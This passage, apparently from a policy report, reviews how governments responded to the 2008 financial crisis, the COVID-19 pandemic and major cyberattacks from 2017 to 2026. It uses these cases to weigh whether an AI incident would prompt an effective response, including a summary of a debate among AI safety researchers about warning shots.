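International rules on bank capital took even longer. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where the world's main bank regulators meet, agreed on the standards known as Basel III. The standards raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5%, plus a buffer of 2.5%. American regulators adopted them in 2013 and phased them in until January 2019, more than ten years after Lehman Brothers failed. The committee agreed on the last part of the package in 2017, and it was still not in force in the United States in late 2026.

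The response lag therefore ranges from a weekend, for the rescue of Bear Stearns, to more than a decade. The slower responses did less harm than they might have because banks began raising capital in 2009, when regulators tested whether they could survive a deeper recession. A bank's basic business also changes far less in five years than frontier models do.

### Which causes Congress addressed

Dodd-Frank addressed several causes of the crisis directly. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to regulate mortgages and other loans. It moved most standard derivatives into clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller so that one firm's failure is less likely to bring down others. It required yearly stress tests of large banks, and it gave the government the power to take over and wind down a failing financial firm, a power that Paulson had lacked.

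It did little about other causes. Companies that issue securities still choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under government control more than 15 years after the takeover. Money market funds suffered a run in 2008 and another in March 2020.

Critics on the right object that the law burdened small banks that had not caused the crisis and ignored the government's part in encouraging risky mortgages. Critics on the left object that the biggest banks stayed as big as before. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argue that capital should be 20 to 30% of a bank's total assets, several times what the rules require. Their criticism is the most serious, since higher capital protects a bank against losses from any cause, including those no inquiry has identified. Even so, large American banks roughly doubled their capital ratios in the decade after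 the crisis, and Congress did far more about the causes of the panic than it had about those of the September 11 attacks.

### Taking away a rescue power

Congress also restricted the emergency lending power that the Fed had used to stop the collapse of Bear Stearns and AIG. Dodd-Frank removed the Fed's authority to make an emergency loan to a single firm, as *Emergency Tools* (2016) explains. The Fed can now make emergency loans only through programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and it may not lend to insolvent firms. Congress put similar limits on guarantees of bank debt and money market funds.

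One argument for these limits is that a firm that expects a rescue takes more risk, and its lenders have less reason to stop it. Another is that unelected officials had committed enormous sums to particular companies without asking Congress. Some politicians thought the limits were too weak. When the Fed drafted its rule, Warren, by then a Democratic senator, and the Republican senator David Vitter complained that it left room for disguised bailouts.

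Opponents argue that nobody can foresee what the next panic will require. The Fed's supporters want it "to be able to respond flexibly and nimbly", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*. Paulson, Ben Bernanke (who led the Fed in 2008) and Timothy Geithner (who led its New York branch) warned in 2019 that Congress had left their successors with weaker tools.

Later events partly support both sides. The Fed opened broad lending programmes within days when COVID-19 struck in 2020, and again after a bank failure in March 2023, so the new limits did not stop it from acting quickly. But the limits have not been tested in the hardest case, in which one giant firm outside the banking system is about to fail. Officials would then have to rely on their power to wind the firm down, which no one has ever used. Congress substituted this power for the Fed's earlier power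 to lend to individual firms, largely because voters were angry about how officials had used the earlier power in 2008.

### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress loosened Dodd-Frank with votes from both parties. The new law raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, but let the Fed apply tougher rules to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed, with Randal Quarles then head of supervision, used that discretion to lighten many of the requirements for mid-sized banks.

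One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups. It had bought long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, according to ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were set to withdraw over $100 billion more when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. Two days later the government guaranteed all its deposits, including the uninsured ones.

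Michael Barr, by then the Fed's head of supervision, led the Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure and published it within seven weeks of the collapse. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers first, but also admitted that its supervisors had been too weak. It found that the changes after the 2018 law had "impeded effective supervision" by lowering standards, adding complexity and encouraging a less assertive approach. It also said that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank stronger (quoted in Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

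Others doubted the link. Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) interprets the September 2023 report by the Fed's inspector general as blaming the looser rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's post, announced the findings of a new review by the consultancy Starling. It concluded that by March 2022 supervisors knew, or should have known, of the bank's weaknesses. It attributed their delay to a culture in which staff felt safer doing nothing unless they were certain, rather than to the 2018 changes or to Quarles. The Fed has not published the full report, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". A June letter to Bowman, posted by the Senate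 Banking Committee (2026), had already challenged the choice of Starling because of its ties to Quarles.

The reviews disagree less than the politicians do, and all of them found that supervisors saw trouble and moved slowly. Starling's conclusion is about why they were slow, but lax rules can also leave a bank weak. Barr's review calculated that under the old rules Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9% short of the cash and easily sold assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to fix the shortfall. But the Fed's stress tests in those years mostly used scenarios with falling interest rates, so an earlier test might well have missed the danger. The rollback probably made the failure somewhat more likely without being its main cause.

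### Capital rules in late 2026

After the failure, regulators first tried to tighten the rules. In July 2023 they proposed a version of the last part of Basel III that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against it, and in 2024 the Fed floated a 9% increase for the very largest, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). In March 2026, under new leadership, regulators proposed a cut. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* puts the cut at up to 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks.

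Regulators had already eased a separate limit on borrowing in November 2025, and the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to its stress tests on 30 September. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to approve the new capital rules by the end of the year, Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*. A lawsuit accuses her of secretly meeting bank chiefs to shape the rules. The Fed wants the court to dismiss the suit as premature, Perera (2026) reported in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*.

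The proposed cuts are percentages of the existing requirement, so a bank that must now hold capital worth 11% of its risk-weighted assets would have to hold about 10.5%, which is still far above the level before 2008. The core of the reform has therefore lasted for more than a decade. But in 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer bureau's staff to stop most of their work, and Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by almost half.

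### Elections after financial crises

Reformers may have less time after a financial crisis than after other disasters, because the crisis also changes who sits in the legislature. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) studied 827 national elections in 20 advanced democracies between 1870 and 2014, and compared the years after a banking crisis with the years after an ordinary recession.

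In the five years after a banking crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. The far left did not gain as much. Governments' majorities shrank, especially in the period after the Second World War, and protests became much more common.

Parliaments also became more fragmented. The study measures fragmentation as the chance that two randomly chosen members belong to different parties. If one party has 60 of 100 seats and another has 40, that chance is about 48%. If three parties have 50, 30 and 20 seats, it is about 63%, and passing a law requires more bargaining. In an earlier study, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi also found more fragmentation after crises, and concluded that the resulting stalemate made serious reform less likely.

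Cohen-Setton, summarising the research for the think tank Bruegel, reports that most of these effects fade within ten years and only the increase in the number of parties remains. Some of the study's classifications are also debatable. It counts Italy's Five Star Movement as far left, which many Italians would dispute.

The United States fits the general pattern, although counting parties doesn't show it because the country has a two-party system. Anger at the bailouts helped the Tea Party movement push Republicans to the right, and in 2010 Utah's Republicans refused to renominate Robert Bennett, a senator who had voted for the rescue. The party gained 63 House seats that November, which ended the chance to pass a law like Dodd-Frank less than four months after Dodd-Frank itself had passed.

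Funke and colleagues also looked at severe economic slumps without a banking crash and found much weaker political effects. If that holds for other kinds of shock, governments' ability to respond to an AI incident could depend on the type of incident. An incident that set off a run on the banks would give governments a strong reason to act, but would then make it harder for them to assemble a majority.

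## COVID-19

In early 2020, most governments had about six weeks between the World Health Organization's (WHO) highest alert and the first overwhelmed hospitals in Europe. That was much less time than the six months American officials had between the rescue of Bear Stearns and the failure of Lehman Brothers.

The COVID-19 outbreak in the Chinese city of Wuhan was a warning to other countries about what would soon reach them, and the pandemic was then a warning to everyone that a worse virus could follow. The pandemic was also far more than a near miss. Chatham House cites an official toll of more than 7 million deaths and estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million deaths above normal levels.

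### December 2019 to March 2020

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed the pandemic's first months in a May 2021 report. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The city's health commission alerted local hospitals on 30 December, and the WHO heard about it the next day through three separate routes. Chinese scientists sequenced the virus within days, and the sequence became public on 11 January. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed on television that the virus was spreading between people.

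| Date in 2020 | Event | Known cases |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down; the WHO's emergency committee splits over whether to declare an emergency | 830 |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency | 98 outside China, in 18 countries |
| 4 February | The WHO's head briefs member states | 176 outside China, in 24 countries |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 118,000 worldwide |
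| 23 March | The United Kingdom locks down | more than 330,000 worldwide |

The declaration of 30 January was the WHO's strongest available warning, but it did not oblige anyone to act. The committee behind it said countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts, but most governments did little. The United States barred most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, against the WHO's advice, and Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings in February, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Many countries waited to act until the WHO used the word "pandemic", which has no legal meaning in the health regulations.

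The Independent Panel called February "a lost month". It thought the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January, but put more weight on what governments did after the warning. Many did not understand the threat or know how to respond. They were also unsure how bad the disease would be, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting.

Delay was very harmful because the outbreak grew so quickly. Known cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling roughly every five days, though some of the increase came from more testing. At that rate, an outbreak grows more than fiftyfold in the 29 days of February. Britain locked down 53 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January, or about 11 doublings later. By METR's fastest estimate, AI time horizons double every 89 days, so 11 doublings would take 2.7 years. On that measure,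 governments would have longer to respond to AI than they had to respond to the virus, though nobody knows how many doublings can pass before a response comes too late.

### The cost of one week

On 16 March 2020, Britain asked people to keep their distance and isolate, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. In November 2025, the official inquiry concluded that the country's four governments had done "too little, too late". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) claims that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. The inquiry also found that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

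The 23,000 figure comes from a model by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which estimated a 48% reduction in deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected to how the inquiry had presented it. The regulator's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* says the summary was too certain in claiming that modelling had "established" the number. Ferguson had also told the regulator that his team's scenario moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The estimate therefore reflects the combined effect of both changes, and an earlier lockdown alone would have saved fewer people. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Connah, accepted that "established" was too strong, but replied that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

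Other critics dispute the substance of the claim as well as its wording. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the inquiry of treating speculation as historical fact. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) makes the more detailed case. The typical person who died of COVID-19 had caught it about 23 days earlier, so rising deaths are a poor guide to whether infections are still rising. The team worked backwards from each day's deaths in English hospitals to the infections behind them, and found that infections had peaked before the lockdown began. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started put the peak slightly earlier still. The Imperial models showed infections surging until the eve of the lockdown,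 which Wood's team attributes to overly rigid assumptions about how transmission could change.

If Wood and colleagues are right, the lockdown did not start the fall in infections in England's first wave, though it probably sped it up. This does not justify the decision to wait. Whatever started the fall, perhaps the voluntary measures and people's own caution, fewer people would have caught the virus that spring if it had come a week earlier. A better objection is that the estimate counts deaths only up to 1 July. Stronger suppression in the spring may have left more people to catch the virus in the autumn, before there was a vaccine, so some of the 23,000 might have died later that year. The true number is very uncertain, but there is good evidence that the delay caused deaths.

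Ministers published their response to Hallett's report on 25 March 2026, six years and two days after the lockdown began (UK Government, 2026).

### Taiwan, South Korea and Canada

The SARS outbreak of 2003 had already given some governments a warning shot. The virus reached 29 countries and killed 774 people. Doctors contained it fairly easily because people with SARS did not infect others until several days after they fell ill. Experts knew that a virus without this delay would be much harder to stop.

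After SARS hit Taiwan hard, the government set up a national command centre and strengthened its infectious disease law. Taiwan's disease control agency was among the first to write to the WHO about Wuhan, on 31 December 2019, and inspectors began boarding flights from the city the same day. The government rationed masks and used travel records to find people at risk. By the end of 2020, Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths among 23 million people, without a national lockdown.

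South Korea learned from MERS, a related virus that infected 185 people there in 2015 and killed 38. The public was furious that officials had concealed which hospitals had cases. Parliament then let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency and let health officials trace contacts through phone and bank card records. The tracing power gave officials broad access to personal data, as did some powers the United States adopted after 2001, but South Koreans could read about it in the statute. Officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases, and approved the first test eight days later. South Korea recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and Britain's death rate that year was about 60 times higher.

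These are the clearest examples of an effective warning shot in the cases so far. The reforms came within a few years, addressed real weaknesses, and still worked when the next virus arrived, 17 years later in Taiwan's case. But both outbreaks had killed people in the countries that reformed. Most other countries watched SARS and MERS from a distance and changed much less. The Independent Panel counted 11 high-level commissions since 2009 that had produced 16 reports on pandemic preparedness, and found that governments had never carried out most of their recommendations.

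A deadly outbreak at home did not always keep a country prepared for the next one. Canada created a national public health agency in 2004, after SARS killed 44 people there. It also had a respected system for spotting outbreaks abroad, but managers had moved the system's analysts to other work, and it stopped issuing alerts in 2019. In 2020, Canada did better than Britain or the United States but much worse than Taiwan.

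Experience with earlier outbreaks does not explain every success against COVID-19. New Zealand had little experience with SARS but contained COVID-19 with the help of its remote location and a strict early lockdown. Taiwan may also have benefited from being an island. Its advantage shrank when the Omicron variant arrived in 2022, while many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated. By early 2023 it had recorded more than 15,000 deaths.

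The Independent Panel found that none of the standard preparedness rankings had predicted how well countries would respond to COVID-19, because the rankings did not account for political leadership, public trust and the ability to adapt. The United States, for example, had the highest total score on the best-known index. Rankings of government readiness for an AI crisis will probably have the same problem.

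### A crisis inside the government

In the United States, the emergency declaration of 31 January 2020 slowed testing for the virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent test kits to state laboratories in early February, but many laboratories could not get them to work. The CDC later found both contamination and a design fault. Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests, but the declaration had triggered a rule requiring each laboratory to get special authorisation from the drug regulator first. The regulator did not relax the rule until 29 February. During those four weeks, the virus spread through American cities that were hardly testing for it.

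Leaders fell ill too. Johnson tested positive on 27 March and later spent three nights in intensive care. His health secretary had the virus around the same time. In Iran, 23 members of parliament had caught it by early March.

Legislatures stopped meeting just as executives took on unusual powers. Canada's parliament suspended its sittings on 13 March, and Britain's went into recess early on 25 March. British ministers signed the legal rules for England's lockdown the next day, and the House of Commons did not debate them until 4 May. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also describes the cabinet as often sidelined, with a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government.

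COVID-19 made ministers ill and disrupted their offices, unlike the September 11 attacks and the collapse of Lehman. An AI incident might also disrupt government if it took down the networks officials use to find out what is happening and talk to one another.

### Abuses of emergency power

Most countries used emergency powers in 2020. *Pandemic Backsliding*, by the V-Dem Institute, which rates democracies and is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, tracks how far governments in 144 countries breached democratic standards from March 2020 to June 2021. Breaches could include setting no end date for the powers, shutting out the legislature, restricting the press or enforcing the rules violently. A V-Dem briefing gives the totals for these breaches.

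| Breaches of democratic standards | Countries, April–June 2020 | Countries, April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The share of governments committing moderate or major breaches fell from two-thirds at the start of the pandemic to 42% a year later. The V-Dem Institute (2020) found in December that breaches persisted in 69 countries, most of them autocratic before the pandemic. Nine democracies committed major breaches and 23 committed moderate ones, according to Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group that summarised V-Dem's annual report for 2021. Restrictions on the media were the most common problem.

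The International Institute for Democracy and Electoral Assistance was harsher, judging that 61% of countries had brought in restrictions that were illegal, disproportionate, indefinite or unnecessary (reported in New Statesman, 2021). The test is broad, and people still disagree about which restrictions were necessary.

The abuses do not seem to have reduced deaths. V-Dem's researchers found no relationship between breaches of democratic standards and COVID-19 death rates, according to Democracy Digest's *Excessive use of emergency powers and limitations of media freedoms*. Autocracies may have hidden some of their deaths, but that would make their results look better than they were, so the conclusion that the abuses didn't help is fairly safe. An early V-Dem Institute assessment named Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies that had limited deaths while maintaining democratic standards.

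About 31% of countries had emergency measures with no time limit at some point. The rest set limits, and many kept to them. Portugal's constitution limits a state of emergency to 15 days unless parliament agrees to renew it. Parliament renewed the first one twice, and it ended on 2 May 2020. Finland used its emergency law for the first time in peacetime and stopped in June 2020. Spain's first state of alarm ended that month too, and in 2021 its constitutional court ruled that the strictest part of the lockdown had been unlawful. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and expired in March 2022. These powers were short-lived compared with the American surveillance programmes after 2001, probably in part because everybody noticed the lockdowns, while almost nobody knew that the American government was collecting phone records.

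### Hungary's rule by decree

Hungary shows how a government can keep emergency powers after it ends the emergency. Viktor Orbán's government declared a "state of danger" on 11 March 2020. The constitution then allowed it to issue decrees that overrode ordinary laws, but each lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended it. On 30 March parliament, where Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats, voted 137–53 for a law that kept all such decrees in force until the state of danger ended. The government would decide when to end it. The law also suspended by-elections and referendums, and made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread distorted facts that hampered the response to the virus.

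Some of the decrees had little to do with public health. One took half of the political parties' state funding. Another let the government create special economic zones, and officials used it to strip the opposition-run town of Göd of its tax income from a large Samsung factory.

In June parliament voted to end the state of danger after 99 days, although critics abroad had predicted that Orbán would never give the power back. At the same time it passed a law that let the government declare a "medical crisis" and restrict movement and business by decree. The government declared a second state of danger in November 2020, and parliament kept extending it until 2022, by which time the pandemic was a weak excuse. In May 2022 parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger, and the government declared one over Ukraine the same day.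 Parliament was still renewing it in late 2025.

Hungary met every formal test that year, with a vote in parliament, a stated reason and an end to the first emergency. V-Dem's falling totals may therefore miss governments that have written their emergency powers into ordinary law and no longer need to breach the standards for emergencies.

### Money for the next pandemic

After the first year, experts had plenty of proposals for preventing another pandemic. The American government adopted several as its own, but Congress would not fund them.

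| Biden administration's request | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jobs plan, March 2021 | $30 billion over four years |
| Pandemic preparedness plan, September 2021 | $65 billion over seven to ten years |
| Budget, March 2022 | $88 billion over five years |

None of these programmes became law. The $30 billion was part of a spending bill that Congress cut down into the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which left it out. Congress added smaller sums through its ordinary budgets, and in December 2022 it created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, which had almost no staff by 2025. The largest request was about 2% of the roughly $4.6 trillion that Congress had provided to deal with COVID-19.

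In Kingdon's terms, the problem was undeniable and the proposals were ready, but political support was lacking. No organised group of voters would have noticed the loss of the $30 billion, and people who followed the negotiations said its supporters had enough influence to get it into the plan but not to protect it from rival demands.

International funding fell short by a similar proportion. In 2016 a commission estimated that pandemics could cause more than $6 trillion in losses over the century, and asked for an extra $4.5 billion a year for preparedness worldwide. In 2022 governments set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help close a funding gap, which the bank and the WHO estimated at $10.5 billion a year. The fund had raised about $2 billion by the end of 2023.

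### The Pandemic Agreement and the American withdrawal

In December 2021, governments decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. After Chernobyl, negotiators produced two conventions in five months. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, points out that the agreement has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Chatham House adds that provisions on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness are either missing or not binding.

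The agreement is also far from binding any country. Countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on the hardest question, how countries that share samples of a dangerous virus will get a share of the vaccines made from them. They had aimed to finish the annex by May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement, which normally takes years, so it was still not in force in late 2026.

Governments did make a more modest reform in 2024, when they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. They added a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one so many of them had ignored. The amendments came into force in September 2025, more than five and a half years after that alarm was declared for COVID-19. The United States had rejected them in July.

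By then the United States was leaving the WHO. Donald Trump had accused the organisation of mishandling the pandemic and deferring to China, and gave notice of withdrawal in July 2020. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office. Trump gave notice again on his first day back, in January 2025, and the WHO lost its largest funder when the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The pandemic had led the WHO's most powerful member to leave, whereas Chernobyl had led governments to give the International Atomic Energy Agency new duties.

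### Research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to learn how it might evolve naturally. The origin of COVID-19 is unresolved. Some scientists and intelligence agencies suspect an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the virus passed from animals to people at a market.

Before COVID-19, laboratory near misses had prompted the American government to restrict risky virus research. In the summer of 2014, the CDC accidentally exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. That October, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. A new review system replaced the pause three years later.

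For five years after COVID-19 began, the US government put no limits on dangerous gain-of-function research as strict as those President Trump ordered in May 2025. His order called for an end to federal funding for this research in China and other countries with weak oversight. It also called for a pause in federally funded research of this kind elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. Officials had 120 days to write the policy and missed the deadline. The order does not ban privately funded work, another president could revoke it, and no treaty restricts such research.

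China acted much faster on the other theory, that the virus reached people through the wildlife trade. On 24 February 2020, its legislature banned the trade in most wild land animals for food. China had also restricted that trade after SARS, but then let much of it resume.

### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccines are the best evidence that a shock can lead a government to do something difficult, quickly and well. The United States announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The drug regulator authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, exactly 11 months after the publication of the virus's genome. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. (Britain had approved the same vaccine nine days before.)

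Drug companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and they do not build a factory for a product that may fail. The US government took on the financial risk of a failed COVID-19 vaccine by buying hundreds of millions of doses in advance and paying for factories during the trials, so that a successful vaccine would be ready to ship. It also backed six candidates using three different technologies. Each trial still enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers. The programme cost around $18 billion, less than the amount later proposed in the jobs plan to prevent the next pandemic.

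The programme built on a lot of earlier work. Scientists studying MERS had learned how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccines use. A 2004 law, which Congress passed because of the anthrax letters of 2001, let the regulator authorise an unlicensed vaccine in an emergency. This response to an earlier shock proved useful 16 years later.

Operation Warp Speed missed some of its targets. Officials had hoped for 300 million doses by January 2021, but manufacturers had delivered about 64 million by the end of that month. Rich countries bought most of the early supply, and COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing scheme, delivered less than half of the 2 billion doses it had promised for 2021. Estimates of the benefit vary widely. A team at Imperial College estimated that the vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year, while John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5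 million up to 2024. Even the lower number would make the program one of the best investments any government has made.

But the American government's support for the technology did not last. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop mRNA vaccines like Pfizer's.

The success is also ambiguous evidence about AI. The government paid companies to do faster what they already wanted to do, and nobody with much power stood to lose. Restraining AI developers would mean stopping companies from doing what they want.

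### Whether the record predicts the response to AI

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, writing as So8res (2022) in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, recalled that in early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to work on pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He argued that if they could not get gain-of-function research banned after a pandemic that had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they should not expect governments to coordinate on AI after a warning shot.

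He thought the pandemic case was much easier than the AI one. Governments fund many of the laboratories, and hardly anyone profits from the experiments. With AI, huge commercial interests favour continuing development, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He said the movement had tried hard and achieved almost nothing. He had some sympathy for the reply that its members were still too junior and would have more influence in 20 years, but he said anyone relying on that should explain why sensible advisers would be so much more influential by then.

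Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, answered that a government can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one. COVID-19 was a single example, and he suggested that there was still perhaps a 10% chance of a sane response. Others named cases where governments had done better: fixing computers before the year 2000, securing Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991, tracking asteroids and responding to September 11. One commenter argued that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many states badly wanted the bomb. Another replied that both superpowers had wanted to stop those states and had the means to do it. A third recalled a finding he attributed to the philosopher Anders Sandberg, that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which suggests that AI would be hard to ban.

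A defender of Soares's view replied that it does not help much to show that governments sometimes perform well, because Soares believes that surviving advanced AI would take a better performance than any government has ever given. That reply is consistent, but it makes the pandemic nearly irrelevant, since someone who believes this would be pessimistic whatever had happened in 2020.

The gain-of-function test is now awkward for both sides. The US government did restrict the research in 2025, but after Trump and many of his allies had embraced the laboratory theory, which seems to have mattered more than the careful lobbying Soares had hoped for. It was probably never a clean test, since a pandemic of disputed origin is a poor warning about laboratories. The disease may have come from an animal market, so a government could reasonably address such markets first.

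COVID-19 is stronger evidence about when governments act than about whether they are willing to. By April 2020 about half of humanity was under some form of lockdown, and governments had closed schools, borders and whole industries at enormous cost, which showed that they could take drastic action against powerful economic interests. Most did so only when people were dying in their own hospitals and milder measures no longer worked, and their interest in prevention faded once the danger had passed. An AI disaster that unfolded over months and left survivors might well produce a similarly forceful response. For a danger that has to be stopped before it does visible harm, the better guide is February 2020, when most governments had not yet taken drastic action.

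Several people who replied to Soares had never counted on governments. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, expected a warning shot to work mainly on the AI companies. Thomas Larsen guessed there was an 80% chance that AI developers and researchers would move substantial resources into safety after a warning shot, and another commenter offered to bet against him. The forecaster Eli Lifland guessed there was a 75% chance that a warning shot would happen, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for it, a 35% chance that they would have the influence to carry the plan out, and a 5% chance that the plan would then make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. Multiplied together, these give 0.66%, which Lifland thought was rather high for a chance of making a difference to AI risk.

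## Major cyberattacks, 2017 to 2026

COVID-19 was one long emergency, but large cyberattacks have come every year or two, and somebody has called almost every one a wake-up call. We can therefore use them to check whether governments respond more strongly to repeated warnings or just get used to them.

### Five attacks in seven years

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment. On 12 May 2017 it spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, according to Chatham House. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. Some trusts shut down their own systems because no central advice had reached them. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address.

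NotPetya followed six weeks later. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. Russian military hackers had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. The shipping line Maersk had to rebuild almost its entire computer network.

Russian spies hid malicious code in updates that SolarWinds, an American software company, sent to about 18,000 customers starting in March 2020. They then chose roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies for closer spying. The victims included the Treasury and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Nobody noticed the attack until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own systems.

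In May 2021 a criminal gang put ransomware on the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days.

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, spent a year or more inside American telephone networks before the press reported the intrusion in September 2024. The group collected call records in bulk, targeted the phones of presidential candidates, and reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

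| Attack | Damage | Time to detection | Public attribution | First binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | About $8 billion worldwide; £92 million for the NHS | Same day | North Korea, after 7 months | British rules for essential services, after 12 months |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Same day | Russia, after nearly 8 months | American sanctions on Russian intelligence, after nearly 9 months |
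| SolarWinds, 2020 | Secrets from nine agencies and about 100 companies | About 9 months | Russia, formally 4 months after discovery | Order to federal agencies to disconnect the software, on the day it became public |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages; a $4.4 million ransom | About a week after the break-in | A criminal gang, after 3 days | Pipeline security directive, after 3 weeks |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Call records of more than a million people | Probably a year or more | China, a month after the first reports | Federal ruling on carriers' security, within 4 months of those reports |

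Some of these measures did little to address the attacks they followed. The British rules implemented a European Union directive adopted ten months before WannaCry. The sanctions punished some of the people behind NotPetya but did not make any company safer. Chatham House credits WannaCry with real reforms in Britain, such as central handling of cyber crises, but found that the international response was minimal because no institution was responsible for it.

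Attribution seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Governments need to identify an attacker before imposing sanctions, but not before ordering a company to improve its security. American officials ordered agencies to disconnect the SolarWinds software before formally blaming anyone for the attack.

### Why pipelines had new rules within three weeks

The attack on Colonial was technically simple, and the hackers never reached the pipeline's controls. But thousands of filling stations ran dry, partly because of panic buying, and the average price of petrol passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. A 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians took far more skill, but the power came back within hours and few people outside the security field remember it.

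The TSA, the airport screening agency, also had the power to act. It is responsible for pipeline security, and the 2001 law that created it lets it issue security directives without the usual public consultation. It had used this power on airlines but had given pipeline companies only voluntary guidelines. In 2014 it had a single employee working on pipeline security. Its clear legal authority made up for this institutional weakness, at least at first.

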